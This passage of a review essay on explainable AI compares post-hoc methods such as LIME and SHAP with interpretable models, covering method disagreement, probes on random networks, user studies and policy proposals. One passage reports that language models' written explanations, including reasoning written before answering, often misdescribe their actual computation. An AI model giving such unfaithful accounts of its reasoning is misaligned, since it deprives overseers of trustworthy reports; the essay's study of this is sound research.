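- **Images:** LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) score single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

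Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

Two post-hoc methods can disagree without either being wrong. In a linear model where a feature has a weight of 2 and an applicant's value is 0, the gradient is 2, while the gradient multiplied by the input is 0. Krishna and colleagues also found disagreement about logistic regression, a model that people can read directly. Some critics still see such disagreement as a reason to abandon post-hoc explanation. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, for example, cites it in calling for neural networks that are interpretable by design.

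In the second loan model, LIME and SHAP both give 20 points for debt and 30 for late payments. On the first model, they differ only because they handle the interaction between the two risk factors differently.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends first checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features, compare the input with the same baseline and treat missing features alike. It then recommends measuring how much of the difference between their results comes from approximation. Only a disagreement that remains after both steps is substantive. Many published comparisons, such as those between plain gradients and Kernel SHAP, fail the first step because the methods compute different quantities.

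Approximation error can be large. LIME relies on random samples, so running it twice on the same input can give different explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the method's main weaknesses. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands and compared how LIME and SHAP responded. When the prediction changed, SHAP's value for age tended to change with it (a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76), but LIME's hardly did (about 0.10). LIME's results for a single case also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, so LIME may have looked stable only because noise hid a real change. The paper offers two other possible reasons, and its experiment could not distinguish between them.

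Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, identify a deeper difficulty: explanations have no ground truth to check them against. Researchers instead measure quality indirectly, and the results depend on settings they can adjust until a preferred method wins. People can also manipulate the explanations themselves, which matters if the company providing them has something to hide.

Questions such as "Which feature mattered most?" are too vague to have a ground truth, but a question that is precise enough does have one. Bilodeau and colleagues could score the attributions in their experiments because they asked what would happen if a particular feature changed by a particular amount.

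### Narrow questions with definite answers

The simplest way to learn what a model would do in a certain case is to run it on that case. The loan applicant needs one query to learn whether paying off the debt would reduce the risk to 30% or 40%. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct queries for this reason. In one of their examples, a user asks whether changing ten pixels by 5%, perhaps where an X-ray has a watermark, can change the output by more than 1%. If the model's output cannot change too quickly, about 20,000 queries will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach is better for testing specific suspicions than for open-ended searches.

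Some explanations carry a guarantee by definition. An anchor is a rule of the form "any applicant like this gets the same decision". With a cut-off of 25%, "anyone with late payments is rejected" has no exceptions in either loan model. "Anyone with high debt is rejected" has no exceptions in the second model but fails in the first, where high debt alone gives a risk of 20%. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor without exceptions is informative even about a tree of unlimited depth, because it fixes the decision over a whole region. An anchor that is right 95% of the time loses this guarantee unless the reader also knows that the tree is shallow. In a complicated model, it is hard to show that a rule has no exceptions, because no sample can cover every possible applicant.

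Counterfactuals also differ in what they guarantee. If a counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision, then every closer input gets the same decision as the original. Search software often returns a counterfactual that is close but not necessarily the nearest, which gives no such guarantee. A decision might also flip back if the applicant's circumstances differ slightly from the suggested ones. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that counterfactuals of continuous models are uninformative without some guarantee of stability. A lender who tells someone to earn €200 more a month should therefore also be able to promise that earning €210 more would work.

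Post-hoc explanations can also be defended as useful even though they are partly false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation as a simplified model for answering certain questions about a larger one. Users have to specify which questions they care about, what form the explanation may take, and how they will measure its errors. On this view, Rudin's surrogate with 90% agreement could be good enough for a developer looking for faulty training data, who can investigate each lead, but unacceptable for telling a person why a court considers them dangerous.

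This is a reasonable standard, but few published explanations meet it. The reviews of explainability papers found that many authors don't evaluate their explanations at all.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability does not avoid these problems, even though it examines the network itself. Its tools come from outside the model, and some of them find patterns even in untrained networks.

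*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the photos, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons* describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. A probe trained on the network's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews did better than chance at predicting whether a review was positive.

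A random network can still pass on information about the words it receives. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that training put the information there, or that the network uses it.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. *The Dead Salmons* cites research in which the autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights, and other work in which the features they found often failed to generalise. Madsen and colleagues, who promote a rival approach, add that a feature can help reconstruct a network's activations without playing a separate part in its computation.

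Researchers can check a probe's result by repeating the experiment on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe reads sentiment almost as well from that copy, the result is weak evidence about what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons* found that this comparison eliminated some false discoveries from probes and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The comparison doesn't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds, because a trained network can also contain information that doesn't affect its output.

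Language models can also explain their answers in words. *The Dead Salmons* lists several studies in which these explanations, including the reasoning that a model writes before answering, often did not accurately describe the model's computation. A model can produce many plausible explanations for the same answer.

### Interventions on a network's internals

The direct way to test whether a network uses a component is to change the component and observe the output. Researchers might switch it off or replace its activity with its activity from a different prompt. If the output changes as predicted, the component had a causal effect on it in that experiment, which is stronger evidence than a probe can give.

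A negative result is harder to interpret. Suppose that two components can each produce the right answer on their own. Switching off either one changes nothing because the other can still produce it, so someone who tests one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons* calls this redundancy overdetermination and considers it common in neural networks.

Positive results can also mislead, because an intervention may put the network into an unusual state and activate a pathway that normally does nothing. The output then changes for a reason unrelated to how the network usually works. The circuits researchers find also vary with small choices in experimental design. Researchers have exhaustively searched very small networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, and they have found causal explanations that fit even random networks.

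More thorough experiments can rule out some of these explanations, but the number of experiments needed grows quickly. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test and more than 166 million groups of three. Large language models have far more components. Researchers therefore usually study one behaviour on one kind of input, such as how a model answers arithmetic prompts. The circuits they find often fail to explain the same model's behaviour on other inputs.

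## Do interpretable models help people more than post-hoc explanations?

User studies show no clear overall advantage for either approach. People can predict the output of a small readable model fairly well, and in one experiment they learned more from a scoring sheet than from Shapley values or counterfactuals, according to most of the tests. But seeing how a model works doesn't reliably improve people's decisions, and it can make them worse at noticing the model's mistakes. Much of the evidence is indirect, because many experiments test only one of the two approaches.

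### Why faithfulness isn't enough

A faithful explanation helps only if people understand it and make better decisions because of it. A doctor with five minutes per patient may not have time to understand a large explainable boosting machine. A loan officer may understand a three-rule list and still not know when to overrule it, because the rules don't show which applicants they misclassify.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but insufficient, since an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be informative. The workshop paper *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think* (2025) argues that researchers have consistently put correctness ahead of usefulness, so they know little about what happens when an explanation is simpler and less exact. Interpretable models have an advantage in faithfulness, but only experiments with people can show whether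 they are more useful.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

User studies are uncommon in both research and practice. Only 11% of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed included one, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. In their survey, only four of the 34 practitioners who used post-hoc methods had done a user study, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

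*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covered many more papers and found a much lower rate. The team found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase suggesting that people had tested or commented on the system. The team read those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of all 18,254, had evaluated their method with people.

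The true share is almost certainly higher. The search terms included combinations such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment. The total also includes any paper that mentions "transparent AI", even if it has no method to test. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they missed nine out of ten evaluations, the share would only be 7%. They also cite the review by Nauta and colleagues, which found user evaluations in about one in five papers, so 10% to 20% is a more realistic estimate for papers at the main computer science conferences.

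Many of the existing evaluations are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some only asked participants whether the method was explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones that had grammatical errors or logical flaws.

Another 109 papers used the language of human testing but had not tested their method on anyone. Some claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Post-hoc research has a similar gap. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed healthcare papers, mostly on post-hoc methods. They searched specifically for user evaluations, but 84 of the 274 papers they examined in detail had none.

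### Reading a model of apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 people that cast doubt on the claim that a readable model needs no testing. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models made the same prediction for almost all the apartments.

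The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows average results for ten ordinary apartments, as reported in the 2021 version of the paper.

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in own estimate of the price |
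|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its predictions with an average error 45% lower than that of people with the eight-feature black box. But visible coefficients helped only when there were few of them. People who saw all eight did worst, even compared with those who saw none.

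Understanding the model better did not help participants make better estimates. Having any model reduced their errors by at least a quarter, but being able to read it made little difference. Participants would have been more accurate on the ordinary apartments if they had copied the model, but those with the simple readable model did not follow it significantly more closely than those with the eight-feature black box.

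The experiment also tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model greatly overpriced. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Their estimates were roughly $100,000 to $125,000 higher, judging by the published group averages, which ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave similar results.

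In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a score of 0.5. Scores did not differ significantly between the simple readable model and the eight-feature black box. This time, people with readable models were no worse at correcting the mistake.

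The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout in the earlier experiments, and that looking at each apartment first had prevented this. They tested this on another 800 people by showing half of them a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with visible coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the difference was no longer significant when there was one. The harm from showing the model therefore seems avoidable if the software flags unusual cases or asks people for their own estimate first.

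These experiments do not compare interpretable models with post-hoc explanations, because people with the black box got no explanation. They also used only one type of model and one task, with members of the public recruited online. Professionals who use the same model every day might learn its weaknesses.

A readable model helped the researchers themselves. They could see the bathroom coefficient, so they knew the model would predict poorly for an apartment with too many bathrooms, and they note that a black box would have been harder to debug. A readable model may therefore help an analyst looking for faults more than it helps someone making repeated decisions.

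### Clinicians with a biased model

One of the larger experiments on post-hoc explanations is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

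Each clinician was supposed to assess two cases alone and six with AI predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray images. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
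|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased AI lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with explanations and 11.3 without. Jabbour and colleagues calculated the difference from unrounded figures as 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have prevented more than half of the loss, had no effect, or made it slightly worse. The study doesn't show that they were useless, but it does show that they weren't an adequate safeguard, because the interval for the loss with explanations, 4.9 to 13.2 points, is well above zero.

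The study also can't show whether an interpretable model would have protected the clinicians better, since none of them used one. In the University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. They would also have to understand an interpretable model's scoring sheet or page of curves in this way.

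### Smaller medical studies

Other medical experiments have found that post-hoc explanations add little or nothing to the benefit of the AI's prediction. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but adding explanations made no significant difference. In a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations did raise the accuracy of 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

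The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with AI, and then with AI and a saliency map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with the saliency map added, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

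Clinicians often like explanations that don't improve their diagnoses. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of clinical software, more than 80% of which used post-hoc methods. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but often their mental effort too. Most of the studies were small, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians.

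More trust is an advantage only if the model is reliable. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), a study of genetic syndromes, clinicians found the AI's support especially useful when it matched their own reasoning. If people value an explanation mainly because it agrees with them, it is unlikely to correct many of their errors.

### Direct comparisons

At least two studies have compared interpretable models directly with explained black boxes. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. They were split into four groups of 100:

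- The first group got no explanation.
- The second got the full scoring sheet of a simple model, with points for each of six features and a pass mark of 210. The applicant had 201.
- The third got a bar chart of Shapley values from a neural network, showing which facts had counted for or against the application.
- The fourth got two counterfactuals from the same network: a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or a term of under 12 months, would have been approved.

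The simple model and the network were about equally accurate on the loan data, with an AUC of 0.8. John-Mathews also picked an applicant for whom both models had the same post-hoc explanation, to make the comparison fair.

Participants then answered two factual questions on each of three topics. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of two.

| Topic | No explanation | Scoring sheet | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
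|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts helped or hurt the application | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How to change the loan request | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen with other facts | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The scoring sheet was the only explanation that significantly improved scores on all three topics. Shapley values gave the best results on which facts had helped or hurt, but on the other two topics, people who saw them did hardly better than people who saw no explanation. The counterfactuals helped people change their request but made them worse at predicting the effect of other changes, possibly because the counterfactuals drew attention away from everything else.

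People also misjudged what they had learned. On a seven-point scale, the Shapley group felt more able to change their request than the group given no explanation (4.46 against 3.97), although their test scores were nearly the same. This mismatch could go unnoticed in studies that measure only whether people thought an explanation helped them.

The questions somewhat favoured the scoring sheet. It listed the points for every possible answer, so participants could look up what would happen with a shorter loan or a different asset. The Shapley chart had no information about alternatives, and it did best on questions about which facts had counted against the applicant, which it showed directly. The ability to look up alternatives is still an advantage of a scoring sheet, and a rejected applicant would want it. But the test did not measure whether people could spot an unfair or mistaken decision.

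The second study, *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022), examined models for public policy and did not find interpretable models easier for people to understand. It also found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Bell and colleagues suggest that interpretable models may have weaknesses as explanations, and that extra information about a model may confuse people. The second suggestion fits the apartment experiment, in which people who saw eight coefficients were worst at predicting the model's output.

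The two results can both be right, since the benefit of a readable model probably depends on its size and on the question people use it to answer. John-Mathews's scoring sheet had 28 rows, but participants needed only a few of them for each answer. People had to use all eight coefficients at once to predict an apartment's price.

The 2021 version of the apartment paper cites a study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists using SHAP, a post-hoc explanation method, and the GAMs in InterpretML, which are interpretable models. The data scientists trusted both too much and often misused them.

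### Which approach the user evidence favours

The evidence supports giving people a short scoring sheet when they need to know what would change a decision. A Shapley chart is a poor substitute, though a counterfactual can help with the specific change it describes. The evidence favours neither interpretable models nor explained black boxes for helping people make better decisions. The apartment experiments compared a readable model with a hidden one, the clinical experiments compared explanations with bare predictions, and John-Mathews tested what people had learned about a decision the algorithm had already made.

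A decisive experiment would give some doctors an EBM and others an equally accurate black box with SHAP. It would include patients for whom both models are wrong, and measure how often the doctors correct those errors and how often they overrule correct predictions. Until researchers run such experiments in several fields, the case for interpretable models must rest mainly on their other advantages, such as exact explanations and easier debugging.

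## Should researchers shift effort from post-hoc explanation to interpretable models?

Critics of post-hoc explanation disagree about what should replace it. Some want simple models wherever they are accurate enough, and others want neural networks that people can interpret. A third group would rather test whether predictions are right than explain them. Defenders reply that people sometimes have to study a model they did not build and cannot replace.

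### A rule against unnecessary black boxes

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions often know things that are not in the database. COMPAS, for example, does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider the seriousness of the crime together with the score, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to. A judge using a scoring sheet could see that the current crime isn't on it. She also writes that she has never found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, despite working on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

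The stronger of Rudin's two proposed rules would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. Developers who release interpretable models to the public could receive a lump sum to make up for lost licence fees. Rudin thinks this rule could stop companies selling recidivism models and possibly credit scores, but she warns that applying it too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

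The weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy justifies using a black box, and vendors would have to try interpretable methods.

Under the stronger rule, someone must prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists, and Rudin puts that burden on the organisation that wants to use a black box. Taken literally, the burden is impossible to meet. CORELS can prove that no rule list built from a given set of conditions scores better on a given dataset, but a GAM or a scoring system might still do so. A company's failure to find a good interpretable model is also weak evidence that none exists if the company profits from not finding one.

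The burden of proof could instead fall on challengers, who would only have to produce one interpretable model that works, but they would need the data to do so. Rudin could compare COMPAS with a three-rule model because the Broward County records are public, while hospitals can rarely publish patient records. A workable policy would probably divide the burden, with vendors testing a specified list of interpretable methods and an independent body letting outsiders try others on the same data.

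"Equally accurate" also needs a definition. If a model gets about 20% of 1,000 test cases wrong, the margin of error is roughly 2.5 percentage points either way. Testing both models on the same cases reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. A small test therefore favours the interpretable model if the vendor must prove that the black box is better, but favours the black box if challengers must prove that the two are equal.

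The weaker rule avoids these problems, but a vendor could report results from a badly built interpretable model. Rudin expects fear of criticism to discourage this, but that fear would work only if critics could rerun the comparison.

The shortage of expertise is a practical objection to both rules. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that it leaves companies choosing between basic interpretable models, such as decision trees, and more competitive off-the-shelf neural networks. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) partially answers this objection by arguing that building a trustworthy post-hoc explainer may take just as much work, because tools that look easy to use hide many choices that affect the quality of their explanations. A company that saves effort by running such a tool with its default settings may get a worse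 explanation.

### Neural networks built to be readable

Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, agree with Rudin about post-hoc methods but don't want to go back to traditional models. They expect developers to keep preferring large neural networks, so they want networks that are interpretable by design. Their concern is with "human-centric" applications, in which a person uses a prediction directly to make a decision. They list five needs for explanations in these applications:

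- **Real-time:** the explanation arrives within seconds.
- **Accurate:** it reflects what the network computes, or at least comes with a level of confidence.
- **Actionable:** it helps people decide what to do.
- **Human-interpretable:** people outside computer science can understand it.
- **Consistent:** similar cases get similar explanations.

They argue that post-hoc methods have weaknesses on all five. On speed, they say that computation often takes tens of minutes, but this is too sweeping because LIME can take only seconds.

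Swamy and colleagues propose two designs. One, InterpretCC, chooses a small set of features, or groups of features, for each case and passes only those to the subnetworks that make the prediction. A hospital could group its data into blood tests, scans and medical history, with a subnetwork for each. The model might then use only the blood tests for an easy case and all three groups for a hard one.

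The second design, I2MD, is for developers. It takes snapshots of a language model during training and extracts a graph from each one showing what the model has learned. Developers can compare the graphs to see when the model learns each skill, and they can add training data to correct its weaknesses.

Swamy and colleagues assess both designs against their own list:

| Need | InterpretCC | I2MD |
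|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes | No |
| Accurate | Yes | Depends on the diagnostics chosen |
| Actionable | Depends on the features | Yes |
| Human-interpretable | Yes | Depends on the diagnostics chosen |
| Consistent | Yes | Yes |

InterpretCC's explanations were not actionable in a breast cancer test, for example, because the features were measurements of cell nuclei.

InterpretCC does not fully deserve the "yes" for accuracy, because its explanation correctly reports which features reached the subnetworks but not how the subnetworks combined them. The part of the network that chooses the features sees all of them, so its choice can carry information about the ones it leaves out. Suppose it learns to select blood tests for patients who are probably ill and scans for everyone else. The network could then predict illness from which subnetwork is active, regardless of the blood test results,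 and it would be misleading to explain the prediction by citing the blood tests.

I2MD is closer to post-hoc analysis than to an interpretable model, since it applies outside tools to snapshots of an ordinary network.

### Testing claims of interpretability

This kind of hidden signal has already been a problem in similar designs. Madsen and colleagues describe methods that train one network to select the important features and another to predict from them. Earlier researchers found that the first network often learned to encode the prediction in its selection.

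Jacovi and Goldberg's warning to check claims of inherent interpretability therefore applies here. Madsen and colleagues give another example, neural module networks, which answer a question by running a short program with steps such as "find", "filter" and "find the largest number". The program is readable, but each step is a black-box network that may not do what its name suggests.

A simple test of InterpretCC would be to keep the selected feature groups the same but replace their values with another patient's. If the prediction hardly changes, most of the information behind it came from which groups were selected.

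Madsen and colleagues think that neither post-hoc nor intrinsic methods have had much success. They describe three newer directions, including training a model so that an existing explanation method becomes faithful to it. Another is to train a model to explain itself, as chatbots appear to do, but the researchers call this potentially dangerous and know of no way to make such explanations faithful.

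The third direction makes faithfulness easy to measure. A common test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and records how much the prediction changes. With an ordinary model, the prediction might change just because text with missing words looks unlike anything in the training data. Developers can avoid this by hiding random words during training, so that incomplete text resembles the training data. They can then search for the explanation that scores best on the test. This approach has worked with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa, without restricting their structure. But the search can be large, since a 100-word text has about 75 million possible sets of five words.

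A model of this kind falls between post-hoc explanation and interpretable modeling. A separate search produces its explanations after training, but the model's training makes it possible to check them.

Testing faithfulness matters most for networks that are only partly readable. With a short rule list or a small GAM, the reader sees the whole computation, so faithfulness is guaranteed and only people's understanding of it remains to be tested. Madsen and colleagues say companies deserve praise for choosing a model because it is interpretable, as long as they also measure the faithfulness of its explanations.

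### Verified performance instead of explanations

Afroogh and colleagues argue that most users need evidence that an AI system works, not an explanation of how it works. Their example is acetaminophen (paracetamol). Clinical testing showed that it was effective, and people have used it safely for decades, although scientists don't fully understand its mechanism. They propose that experts in each field test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify the systems that perform well. Users would rely on the certified systems much as patients rely on prescriptions.

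Afroogh and colleagues' plan includes standard tests for each field, expert review panels, regular audits in different settings, and networks of specialists who can challenge a system's results. They accept that simple interpretable models may be preferable where they perform adequately.

The philosopher Alex London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, and *"Just" accuracy?* quotes London as writing that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are common in medicine. According to *Diffused responsibility*, he wants evidence of a model's accuracy and reliability to take priority over explainability, which he thinks can sometimes be deceptive or harmful.

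Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also recommend rigorous validation in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), but for a narrower reason. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, provide transparency or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. Better methods could therefore weaken their case, whereas London's argument would still apply even if every explanation were faithful. Ghassemi, also a co-author of Afroogh's, does see a use for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article about a talk she gave, recommends using them to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

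The main objection to relying on validation is that it uses past data. Acetaminophen is the same substance in every hospital, but a model's inputs can change. Rudin notes that new X-ray equipment can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. Afroogh and colleagues themselves mention sepsis models that detected patterns in hospital workflow instead of the disease. Such a model could pass every test at one hospital and fail when staff there change their routines. Repeated audits should eventually reveal the problem, but an interpretable model might reveal it before any patient is harmed.

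Average accuracy can also hide errors in particular cases. Suppose a model is wrong for half the patients in a group that makes up 2% of the total, and for 4% of all other patients. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%. Validation would not reveal the problem unless someone thought to test that group separately, and even then it would not show which of those patients had received a wrong prediction.

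The experiment with clinicians and a biased model showed that explanations don't reliably remedy such errors. But the model also misled clinicians who got no explanation, so expert review of individual outputs isn't a reliable safeguard either. This is a problem for Afroogh and colleagues' plan where it depends on experts catching mistakes as they occur. Testing before deployment doesn't have this weakness. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge other risks, including that expert panels could slow deployment, introduce their own biases or come under the control of powerful interests.

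### What post-hoc methods are useful for

The case for post-hoc methods is strongest when the model can't be replaced. If a court wants to know why a lender's model rejected someone two years ago, building a better model won't answer the question. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) mentions legal proceedings as one case where people may need to explain a model retroactively.

Outside auditors often have even less access. They may have records of a company's decisions but no way to submit new cases. A common workaround is to train a second model to mimic the company's model and then explain the mimic. Rawal and colleagues show that the explanation can depend on which mimic the auditor chooses, so the company can dispute it.

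Their own method, Rule of Thumb, needs only the recorded inputs and outputs. It fits the formula

output ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

where fⱼ is a learned function of feature j, G is a constant, and F converts the total to a probability if necessary. During fitting, the method hides random features, so that the formula gives a reasonable estimate from whatever information is available. A feature counts as important if learning its value changes the estimate a lot.

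This formula is a GAM, so the auditor is using an interpretable model to study a black box. Rawal and colleagues say they avoid mimic models, but their formula is also fitted to imitate the black box's outputs. It can include information the black box never received, such as race, so an auditor could make the mistake Rudin attributes to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

Another case is language models available only through a company's online interface. By default, SHAP needs 500 extra queries to explain one output and LIME needs 5,000. For an employer screening 10,000 CVs, that would be 5 million queries with SHAP or 50 million with LIME. Rule of Thumb needs no extra queries because it works from outputs the employer already has.

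Debugging is a common use of post-hoc methods. In the practitioner survey, 18 of the 34 people who had used these methods wanted to debug a model. Afroogh and colleagues accept this use, in which a false lead wastes only a developer's time.

Explanations may also point to biases that nobody thought to measure. Madsen and colleagues describe an investigation of automated hiring that found a hospital had accepted only candidates with programming experience when it needed people to enter patient data. In another case, applicants for a clerk's job were rejected if they did not mention floor-buffing. Fairness metrics compare groups that someone has already defined, and nobody would have thought to group applicants by whether they mentioned floor-buffing. But explanations may miss such problems too. In a later paper, Adebayo and colleagues warn that post-hoc methods may be ineffective at detecting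 spurious correlations that are not already known.

The third use is scientific discovery. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. A scientist who wants to understand a disease can learn from an imperfect explanation of an accurate model, as long as the explanation suggests a hypothesis that experiments then test.

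For example, suppose that 5 of 100 genes affect a disease. An explanation of an accurate model lists ten genes, and three of them are among the five. Seven of the ten are wrong, but a laboratory that tests the whole list finds three of the disease genes with ten experiments. Testing genes at random would take about 50 experiments on average to find three.

Afroogh and colleagues object that post-hoc methods explain the model, not the world. A model may rely on a feature that has no relationship with the outcome. For example, draughts might distort a thermometer's reading while a second sensor measures only the draughts. The second sensor's readings are unrelated to the temperature, but a good model will use them to correct the thermometer's. Someone reading a feature attribution could then wrongly conclude that draughts are related to the temperature.

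This is a good reason to test hypotheses, but not a reason to prefer interpretable models. A linear regression would also give the draught sensor a large weight, and a reader could draw the same wrong conclusion from it.

### Definitions before more methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin and Himabindu Lakkaraju (a co-author of *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*), prefer interpretable models where feasible. But they write that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Steerling-8B is a partial exception among language models. The group's view is compatible with Rudin's earlier position, which concerned high-stakes decisions and relied mainly on tabular data.

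They mainly object that researchers keep inventing methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve. Only 11% of the conference papers they analysed formally defined any goal for explanations. Even LIME requires users to choose the distance setting σ without specifying which question the explanation answers at each value.

An explanation can also be correct but useless. A saliency map might highlight a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, without helping the radiologist decide what to do about it. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore want each paper to state a precise goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, identify a real use, and evaluate the method with its intended users.

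They discuss the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as happened in deep learning. They answer that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions improved on shared benchmarks, whereas explanation research has no comparable measure. This is a strong reply, and it also applies to new interpretable networks whose inventors never test whether anyone can understand them.

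They mainly criticize methods meant to help users, not research on model internals for scientific understanding. That could exempt much of mechanistic interpretability, one of the largest topics in their count. They also don't call for a pause in developing methods.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts, and researchers could settle them for a particular use.

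| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Can an interpretable model match the black box? | Well-built models of both kinds, tested on the same data |
| Will a validated model keep working? | Tests on later cases and at new sites |
| Do explanations help people catch errors? | Experiments that include cases the model gets wrong |
| What does it cost to make a large neural network readable? | Otherwise identical networks trained with and without the readable design |

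The answer will vary by task. An interpretable model may match a black box at predicting loan defaults but fall well behind at recognising speech, so researchers can't decide how to divide their effort from a general claim about whether interpretable models are accurate enough.

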